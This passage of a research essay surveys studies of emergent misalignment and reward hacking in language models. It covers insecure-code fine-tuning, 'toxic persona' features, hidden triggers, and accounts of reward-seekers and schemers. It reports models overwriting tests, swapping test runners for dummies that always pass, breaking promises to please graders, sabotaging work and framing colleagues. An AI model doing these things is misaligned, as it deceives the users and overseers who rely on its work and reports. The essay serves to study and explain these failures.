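The teaching control uses the same insecure code as the original training data and changes only the requests. A weight on "contains a security flaw" would rise equally with either dataset, so it can't explain why only the original produced misalignment. The feature that matters has to depend on both the request and the reply, such as "harms a user who did not ask for this", so an observer who listed only properties of the code would miss it. Every reply in the teaching data scores 0 on that feature, so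 that data provides no signal for changing its weight.

Later experiments complicate this interpretation. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching data and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they reworded the questions to sound like a teacher preparing class materials, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT-4o trained on the same data. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording.

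In Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, Nadaf found hardly any sign that the stated purpose mattered. The first step of training on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the teaching version, by about 7 percent of the effect the two shared. After 375 steps, the difference had disappeared or reversed. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. Models therefore seem to vary in whether they distinguish requested harm from other harm.

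### A persona feature that raises and lowers misalignment

If training changes something general, researchers should be able to find it inside the network. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into a large number of directions, many of which people can interpret. These directions are also called features, although they are parts of the network's activity and not properties that an observer assigns to a reply. The search had three steps:

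1. Measure how much fine-tuning on bad data raised the activity of each of 2.1 million internal features.
2. Take 1,000 features whose activity rose, and add each one artificially to the original model's activity. This is called steering.
3. Keep the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers without making the model incoherent, and check that subtracting them from the fine-tuned models reduces misalignment.

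The most effective feature responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced malicious answers. Steering the insecure-code model away from it almost eliminated misalignment, but this was less effective in the model trained on bad legal advice. The feature also became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, a level at which the usual questions did not yet reveal any misalignment.

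This is causal evidence that something inside GPT-4o affects behaviour on many topics at once, as a general weight would. It doesn't show that the model scores its options for harmfulness, because the feature could instead make the model imitate a certain kind of character.

In a similar test on Qwen2.5-14B, Nadaf had the model read identical replies after an instruction that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and used the difference in its internal activity to define a small set of "persona" directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. However, removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. This weakens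 the evidence from the drop to zero, because a model that hasn't learned the narrow behaviour won't generalise from it.

### Retraining on good examples

The weights in the table also imply that training on secure code would repair the assistant more fully than training on good health advice. If the assistant with weights of −1.8 and 3.2 trains on secure code, and the change again divides evenly, both weights return to their starting values. If it trains on good health advice instead, the change divides between the general weight and a new weight for health. The general weight falls to −3.4, which reduces harmful replies on topics other than coding and health to about 3 percent, but the coding weight stays at 3.2 and the assistant still writes insecure code 45 percent of the time.

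Wang and colleagues observed this pattern. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1 percent, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. After retraining, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

The speed of the repair may be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found at first that a few good examples reversed misalignment almost immediately, but later traced most of this effect to a difference in length between the good and bad replies. With that difference removed, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Short length may have been an easier cue for the models to learn than harmlessness.

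### One general weight or several?

Models trained on different topics change in similar ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three models, one trained on bad medical advice, one on bad financial advice and one on bad sports advice. It used fixed pairs of answers to unrelated questions, with one misaligned answer in each pair. For all three models, fine-tuning raised the relative likelihood of the misaligned answer in nine of ten pairs held back for validation. Apart from its scale, this change in relative likelihood is the difference in implicit reward described earlier. The medical model wrote the answers, so the financial and sports models were not just repeating their own training.

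Narrowly fine-tuned models misbehave in different ways depending on their training data, which a single weight on harmfulness would not explain. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a feature associated with sarcasm did produce factual errors.

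Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied the broad effects of narrow fine-tuning with eight open models and 13 training datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out test questions from the same domain as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different profiles across these behaviours. An observer would need several general weights to describe these profiles, and would have to explain why each dataset changes some weights more than others.

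### How strengthening one feature strengthens others

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose that the links come from how networks store features. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. The internal activity h at some point in the network is roughly a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by that feature's strength fᵢ:

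h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Suppose fine-tuning pushes the activity along the direction for insecure code, by an amount α:

Δh ≈ α × d_insecure

The strength of any other feature j is read off by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction, so it changes by

Δfⱼ ≈ dⱼ · Δh ≈ α × (dⱼ · d_insecure)

If the directions have length 1, the last factor is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. With a similarity of 0.2, raising the insecure-code feature by 10 raises the other feature by 2. The off-diagonal entries of the saliency matrix in the maze study play the same role.

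Minegishi and colleagues tested this by comparing features that respond to insecure code, secure code and toxic text in five models. They also counted misaligned outputs after fine-tuning on each kind of code.

| Model | Similarity of insecure-code and toxic features | Similarity of secure-code and toxic features | Misaligned outputs after insecure code | Misaligned outputs after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
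| Gemma 2 2B | 0.209 | 0.047 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.173 | 0.044 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.139 | 0.051 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.303 | 0.045 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 0.076 | 81 | 11 |

In every model, insecure-code features lie closer to toxic ones than secure-code features do, and insecure code causes more misalignment. Gemma models with more overlap also show more misalignment. This relationship does not hold across families, since Llama has the most overlap but fewer misaligned outputs than three of the other models. Secure code produced 56 misaligned outputs in the smallest Gemma model despite a similarity of only 0.047.

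Minegishi and colleagues then removed the half of a mixed dataset closest to toxic features. Misaligned outputs from Gemma 2 2B fell from 87 to 57, compared with 84 after removing a random half. Removing examples that a language model picked out as toxic worked about as well, leaving 59. They acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational, since they did not move features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changed.

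The teaching control is a difficulty for this account. Both versions of the training data contain the same code, so they should have the same side effects if features of the code alone determined the overlap. The account can explain why the side effects differ only if the request changes which internal features the code activates.

### Why training prefers the general solution

Overlap explains how a general change could happen, but a model could still learn only the narrow behaviour. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues tried to make a model do this, using 6,000 examples of bad medical advice as training data. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones.

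Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not solve the problem. The model was still broadly misaligned with one bad example for every five good ones. With about one for every twelve, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model then rarely gave bad medical advice either (less than 5 percent of the time).

Adding a penalty did produce a narrow solution, which ordinary training doesn't produce. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to penalise any departure from the original model on non-medical questions. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

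Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that the general solution fitted the medical data better than the narrow one with a smaller change to the network's parameters, and that its fit worsened less when they added random noise to that change. A narrow model became generally misaligned when they removed the penalty and continued training it on bad medical advice.

The general solution fits even purely medical data better than the narrow one, possibly because a narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not. A question about jaw pain might count as dental, so the narrow model gives the bad answer a lower probability. A generally misaligned model doesn't need to lower it, because its bad answers don't depend on the topic being medical. This explanation still needs testing, and it leaves open why bad medical advice and praise for dictators share a direction in the network.

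### Misalignment fades with distance from the training data

A general weight shifts the log odds of a harmful reply by the same amount on every prompt. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a much less even effect. They measured how far 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to that data drew the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the network layer that gave the best correlation, so forecasts for single prompts would be less accurate.

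The format of the training data also had a substantial effect on the rate of misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the code versions produced less misalignment.

They also tested whether the same internal direction accounts for misalignment regardless of the training data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 percent. If both datasets had raised the same general weight, removing either direction should have lowered the medical model's misalignment.

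A utility function could allow for this by making the shift in each prompt's log odds depend on how similar the prompt is to the training data. Researchers can measure similarity before fine-tuning, so they could use this function to forecast the shifts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts how misaligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. But a utility function of this kind replaces the single weight on harmfulness with one that varies from prompt to prompt.

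### Misalignment behind a trigger

Developers rarely train on bad data alone, and mixing in good data can hide the effects of bad data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful and harmless conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the usual questions. When they asked the same questions but told the model to answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data, the rate was 25.0 percent for that mixture and 22.3 percent for one with only 20 percent insecure code.

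In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to someone who felt bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the person was on a fishing trip. The effect was smaller when training on insecure code was followed by training on 10,000 good conversations. The rate of misaligned answers was then close to zero on the usual questions and 0.41 percent with the coding format.

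The two weights in the earlier table can explain the basic pattern. Good conversations in the training data keep the general weight at −5, so the whole increase has to be in the coding weight, as in the table's second row. The assistant then behaves well unless a prompt looks like code. A single weight on harmfulness could not produce this pattern.

Even two weights don't explain some details. When Dubiński and colleagues offered GPT-4o one wish and used the coding format, the rate of misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share grew. Six training runs at each of three mixtures made chance an unlikely explanation. This is a problem for the two-weight account because more insecure code should not reduce a weight on harmfulness.

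The triggers can also depend on wording more than meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, along with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the trained models rarely or never identified themselves as Hitler without the instruction, but they nearly always did with it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also led them to identify themselves as Hitler at a substantial rate, the opposite of what one would expect from its meaning, although results varied widely between training runs. These tests kept a distinctive answer format from the training data.

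### Values or writing style

Emergent misalignment involves a broad feature changing when a narrow one would have been enough. Models can also learn a superficial feature in place of the value behind a choice. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pairing values with superficial features and then reversing the pairing. A model saw a user repeatedly choose, for example, a formally worded option that avoided harm over an informally worded one that favoured justice. It then had to predict whether the user would choose an informally worded option that avoided harm or a formally worded one that favoured justice.

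The examples show only that the value and the style together make an option more attractive, while the test shows which has the larger weight. Across nine models, predictions followed the value in 30 percent of trials, so the style outweighed it by 0.85 in log odds. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the figure only to 33 percent, and letting them reason first lowered it to 25 percent.

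The models in this experiment learned from 5 to 40 examples in a prompt rather than through fine-tuning, and they predicted a user's choices instead of making their own. The examples support both answers equally well, so following the style is not strictly a mistake. But the same design would work for fine-tuning, and it would test whether developers who reward honest replies in a polite tone are teaching honesty or politeness.

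### Predictions, later fits and failures

The model with a general weight and a coding weight yields two predictions once we know that insecure code has raised the general weight. The first is that good examples from another subject will reduce misalignment more than they reduce insecure coding. The second is that good conversations in the training mixture will confine misalignment to prompts that look like code. Neither prediction requires fitting another weight, and experiments support both.

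The utility-function model would not have predicted the original discovery. Nothing in it favoured the general weight over the coding weight, and it would have allowed a rate of 1 percent or 80 percent as well as the observed 20 percent. It also fits the teaching control only after the observer has chosen a feature that depends on the user's request. To forecast such results, researchers would need to know how easily training changes each feature in a language model, as Brown and Young estimated for their maze agents. Measurements of overlap and distance are a start, but so far they predict which prompts or datasets are riskier better than they predict how often a language model will misbehave.

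Adding more weights could make the model fit the different profiles of misalignment, the directions that fail to transfer and the triggers that depend on wording. But with enough weights, the model would describe each fine-tuned network separately and predict little about the next one. Misalignment also falls as the share of insecure code rises, which is harder to fit because it contradicts the idea that more training on harmful replies increases the weight on harm.

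## Which other descriptions of a trained policy might predict better?

Three other descriptions predict some effects of training that a single set of feature weights misses, though none does so reliably. One treats a policy as a collection of tendencies that reward has strengthened. Another treats it as a character that the model learned to play from its pretraining text. The third describes it by the motivations that would have caused their own reinforcement. A utility function whose weights vary with context can reproduce all three, so they don't rule one out, but they are useful because they limit how those weights can vary.

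### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and is neither a trained system's goal nor a kind of utility function. Suppose someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Training strengthens rules such as "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". If the robot later learns how the button works, it has no reason to press it, because training never strengthened any thoughts about the button. It even has a reason not to, since pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, and the robot would then put away less trash.

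Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward, such as running right in CoinRun, as strongly as it selects for having reward as a goal. This is a reply to the common objection that training selects for policies that get high reward, so it should produce policies that have reward as their goal. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but most people don't make that their main aim.

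Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, extends this into an account of values. A shard is a tendency that influences decisions in certain contexts, and several can be active at once. A coding assistant might have one shard for making failing tests pass and another for answering users' questions candidly.

Turner has since withdrawn one of the arguments for this view. A robot might learn to handle trash long before it learns what reward is, but a language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. If it thinks about reward while solving a task, training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a model that mainly pursues the reward signal.

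### A character from the pretraining text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns in pretraining to predict how many kinds of people and fictional characters behave, because it has to do this to continue novels, speeches and forum arguments. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. We can predict the effect of training on a particular reply by asking what sort of character would give it, since training should make the Assistant more like that character.

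In its strictest form, this description treats training as Bayesian updating over characters. Suppose a model assigns a 99 percent chance that the Assistant is conscientious and a 1 percent chance that it is a cheat. When a repair fails, a conscientious assistant fakes the test 2 percent of the time and a cheat does so 80 percent of the time. One faked test in the training data multiplies the odds that the Assistant is a cheat by 40, which raises the probability to 29 percent. A second faked test raises it to 94 percent. But if the user had asked for a fake test, both characters would probably have supplied one, so the odds would hardly change.

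The characters that models adopt also have traits that do not appear in the training data. For example, models trained to use archaic bird names have also produced the claim that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century. Someone might predict this by asking what sort of person uses such names, but not from a utility function that merely puts weight on using them.

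Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. In one experiment, a user's message said that a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability question and a request for help in poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the Assistant. It chose the coin result that led to the harmless question in 88 percent of cases, and the other result in 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the message, the pretrained model typically gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Its traits might leak into other characters, or the network might have acquired preferences of its own.

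A model might also switch between characters. Suppose developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who lies, or switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. Both characters would give the same answers about the Olympics, but only the liar would be likely to deceive users about other things.

### Motivations that cause their own reinforcement

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in December 2025. It treats a policy as a set of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it favours lead training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. Describing a policy this way is meant to predict its behaviour and doesn't imply that the network contains anything resembling a motivation.

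To see which patterns training will favour, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph. For the coding assistant, a simple version is

action → tests pass and a reward model approves → reward → influence after training → long-term results

An assistant could be motivated by any point on this chain. It might want the tests to pass and the reward model to approve, or want reward itself, or want to keep its influence after training. It might also want something much later, such as power, and need that influence to get it. If faking tests is the best way to earn reward, all these motivations lead a competent assistant to fake them. Training reinforces behaviour, so it strengthens these motivations equally. An assistant motivated to report failures honestly earns less reward, and that motivation loses influence.

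Mallen and Shlegeris use "reward-seeker" for an assistant that wants reward itself, and "schemer" for one that wants influence as a means to later goals. A "kludge" combines several narrower motivations, such as pleasing the reward model in conversation and passing tests in coding. It can also include habits with no goal behind them, so shards fit this account.

The graph cannot separate these possibilities, so the model also needs assumptions about which motivations a network learns most easily. A reward-seeker might be simpler than a long list of habits, but habits might be quicker to apply because they require less reasoning. Pretraining might make the developers' intended motivation easy to learn even if it earns slightly less reward. Mallen and Shlegeris expect all these influences to matter, and do not expect training to find the motivation with the highest reward.

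Mallen later clarified that the model is meant mainly for the short to medium term. It is a guide to what one round of training favours, but it leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motivations, which might turn out to be the main influence on them. Motivations could also change after training, as copies of a system share memories and learn from one another.

### What each account predicts about a cheating coder

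Suppose developers have rewarded a coding assistant for faking test results. They then talk to it about other subjects, tell it in a system prompt that graders now reward honest reports, or train it further on honest conversations. In their simplest forms, the accounts predict different results:

| Account | Honesty in ordinary conversation | Prompt about the new grading | Effect of further training on faked tests |
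|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced tendencies | Little change | Still fakes, because failing tests trigger the habit | Little change |
| Persona | Less honest | Depends on the character | Fakes fewer |
| Reward-seeker | Honest where it expects a reward for honesty | Stops faking if it believes the prompt | Little change if it thinks coding graders still reward fakes |
| Schemer | Honest when a lie might put its plans at risk | Stops faking while it expects checks | Fakes fewer if it expects checks |

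The behavioral selection model allows all of these outcomes except a change of character that earns no reward. This makes it better for listing possible dangers than for forecasting what a particular model will do.

### Does cheating spread beyond coding?

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in real coding environments also became misaligned elsewhere, for example sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. A change in the models' character could explain this, while a habit confined to coding would not.

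Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they report that the models cheated consistently but that wider misalignment was inconsistent. One version of Olmo 3 7B gave misaligned answers to 2.5 percent of a standard set of general questions, but behaved badly in 65 percent of runs of a test in which it could frame a colleague. Some of its misalignment may have had a cause other than cheating, since a control model that could not cheat in training also became more misaligned.

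Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no misalignment beyond reward hacking. They trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that had many different loopholes. The models learned to overwrite tests, copy expected answers and replace the test runner with a dummy that always reported success. Yet their misalignment scores were about zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests, apart from occasional failures on one test that Kimi had also failed before training.

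The cheating spread to new tasks, but unevenly. In one maze task, the models could have searched the files for the scoring program and exploited it. They rarely looked for it, but succeeded when they did. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, rather than a general drive for reward or a bad character. This result best fits the description of a trained policy as a set of reinforced tendencies.

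The same two models do become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, so they can undergo the general change that the persona account predicts. One difference is that MacDiarmid and colleagues first taught their models about cheating through invented documents or prompts. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that such documents might lead a model to treat cheating as a single trait and associate it with a malicious character. Golechha and colleagues found that such documents could increase misalignment even before reinforcement learning began. The persona account may therefore predict better when training includes text about what the model's behaviour means.

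According to *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, supervised fine-tuning can also spread cheating to more harmful tasks. Training GPT-4.1 to cheat where it did little harm raised its rate of cheating on those tasks from 28 to 78 percent. The model learned more than a fixed set of coding tricks, but the spread was still from one kind of cheating to another. None of these studies directly measured everyday truthfulness, which is what the cheating coder's users would care about.

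### Prompts and beliefs about the grader

The persona account explains why changing the training prompt can change what a model learns. If the prompt says that cheating is acceptable during an exercise, cheating is weaker evidence of bad character. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling a model that cheating was acceptable reduced wider misalignment.

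If the persona account is right, prohibiting cheating should make the wider misalignment worse when a model cheats anyway, because a character who cheats after a clear prohibition is less trustworthy than one who cheats without being told not to. Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov switched to prompts that described cheating as unsafe and completely unacceptable. Cheating dropped briefly and then recovered, with almost no change in wider misalignment. The models never mentioned the prohibition in the transcripts that the researchers read. The result is only weak evidence against the persona account, because the models had already learned to cheat and trained with the new prompts for only about 50 steps.

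A reward-seeker should behave differently when its beliefs about what the grader wants change. Stating the grader's preferences in a prompt is an unreliable way to test this, because a capable model may suspect a trick. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned models on invented news articles, memos and textbooks. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy learned the opposite. Each copy was taught both beliefs because a model taught only about the grader might assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

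The researchers tested two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They gave both a coding task in which the model had to promise not to use an editing tool that it needed.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A utility function can describe this result with one weight on "the grader rewards it" and another on "leadership wants it". Swapping the two beliefs changes the log odds of breaking the promise by twice the difference between the weights. The grader weight is therefore larger than the leadership weight by about 0.4 at the early checkpoint and 2.1 at the late one. A simple coding habit would not explain the difference between the two conditions, because the task is the same in both.

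Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. When they swapped the beliefs about one style choice, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

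They infer that the models learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader, because the documents never mentioned the tricks the models had used in training. This can still fit with the idea of a toolkit if the tendency operates mainly in coding. A model can follow a grader's stated preference on a short programming task without searching an unfamiliar environment for ways to earn reward. Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given set of situations.

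These results make it harder to predict a language model's behaviour without considering what it believes about reward. They don't refute Turner, because following the grader's preference for certain quotation marks is different from trying to control the reward signal. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

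### Would further training fix the cheating?

The persona account predicts that honest examples on almost any subject will help, while the reinforcement account predicts that developers must train the assistant on coding tasks. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier partly support both, since good examples on another subject reduced general misalignment more than they reduced insecure coding. Mallen and Shlegeris also point to an Anthropic model that is inclined to cheat in coding but behaves well in chat.

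Further training might change only a reward-seeker's beliefs about what graders want. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence for this concern from earlier work, in which training against scheming generalised much less well when the model was more aware of its graders. The model could be honest in every graded conversation, and a developer could still not know what it would do if it thought nobody was checking. Repeating the belief experiment after the training would help show whether honesty still depended on the grader.

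### What context-dependent weights cost

A utility function can match any of these accounts if its weights can vary with context. For instance, the assistant could put a low weight on honesty in coding and a high one in conversation. Turner denies that reward is a utility function, but he doesn't deny that a trained policy can have one. In the maze experiments, reward gradually strengthened feature weights, and those weights formed a utility function. The persona account explicitly attributes preferences and goals to the Assistant, and a reward-seeker has a utility function over reward.

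The cost of this flexibility is the number of weights. Ten features need ten weights if the weights never change, but 200 if each of 20 contexts has its own set. The rival accounts can describe the same contexts with fewer numbers, if their assumptions hold:

| Description | Numbers for 20 contexts | New numbers for another context |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights everywhere | 10 | 0 |
| The same weights, with two exceptions in coding | 12 | 0 |
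| Three characters, mixed differently in each context | 70 | 2 |
| The same weights, plus one on the grader's approval | 11, plus beliefs about the grader | Beliefs about the grader |
| Separate weights in every context | 200 | 10 |

The description with two exceptions is a simple version of the reinforcement account, in which coding practice changed only a couple of tendencies. The persona version has three characters with ten weights each, plus two numbers per context that set the chances of each character. To predict a reward-seeker, an observer needs to know what the model thinks the grader rewards in each context, which researchers can investigate separately.

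If each context has its own weights, an observer who has studied 20 contexts well still cannot predict choices in the next one. The other descriptions can make a prediction there, which could turn out to be wrong. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their kludges have the same problem, because a large enough collection of context-dependent motivations could describe any behaviour. As with features, an observer has to specify the contexts before seeing the choices.

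### Will more capable systems be more unified?

Defenders of utility functions can reply that later models will be more coherent than today's patchwork. Exploitation arguments give one reason to expect this, and Mallen and Shlegeris give another. A patchwork of habits does badly on an unfamiliar task that none of the habits suits. If the model knows what would earn reward on that task, training will strengthen a more general motivation that uses this knowledge. General motivations should therefore gain influence as tasks become more varied. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one narrow motivation for each might be enough.

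The evidence is mixed. In *Utility Engineering*, a single ranking fitted the stated choices of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. The grader's influence on o3 also grew during training across a range of coding tasks, although Højmark and colleagues found a smaller and less certain increase on two of their four main tests. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rankings between writing tasks more than any weaker model in the same study.

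Yudelson and Ivanov think that their models' limited ability may partly explain why cheating spread so unevenly. Repeating the experiment with stronger models would test this. If stronger models searched unfamiliar environments for loopholes, the uneven spread would look like a temporary limitation. If they understood the loopholes but still used them only in coding, it would look more like a lasting feature of how training shapes a policy.

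A more unified system would be easier to describe, but not necessarily safer. If it were unified around the grader's approval, its behaviour would be hard to predict where there was no grader. It might instead be unified around the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues say that, in their experience, the persona account did not become worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, even though developers greatly expanded post-training that year. They still think much more training could give a network goals that don't belong to any character.
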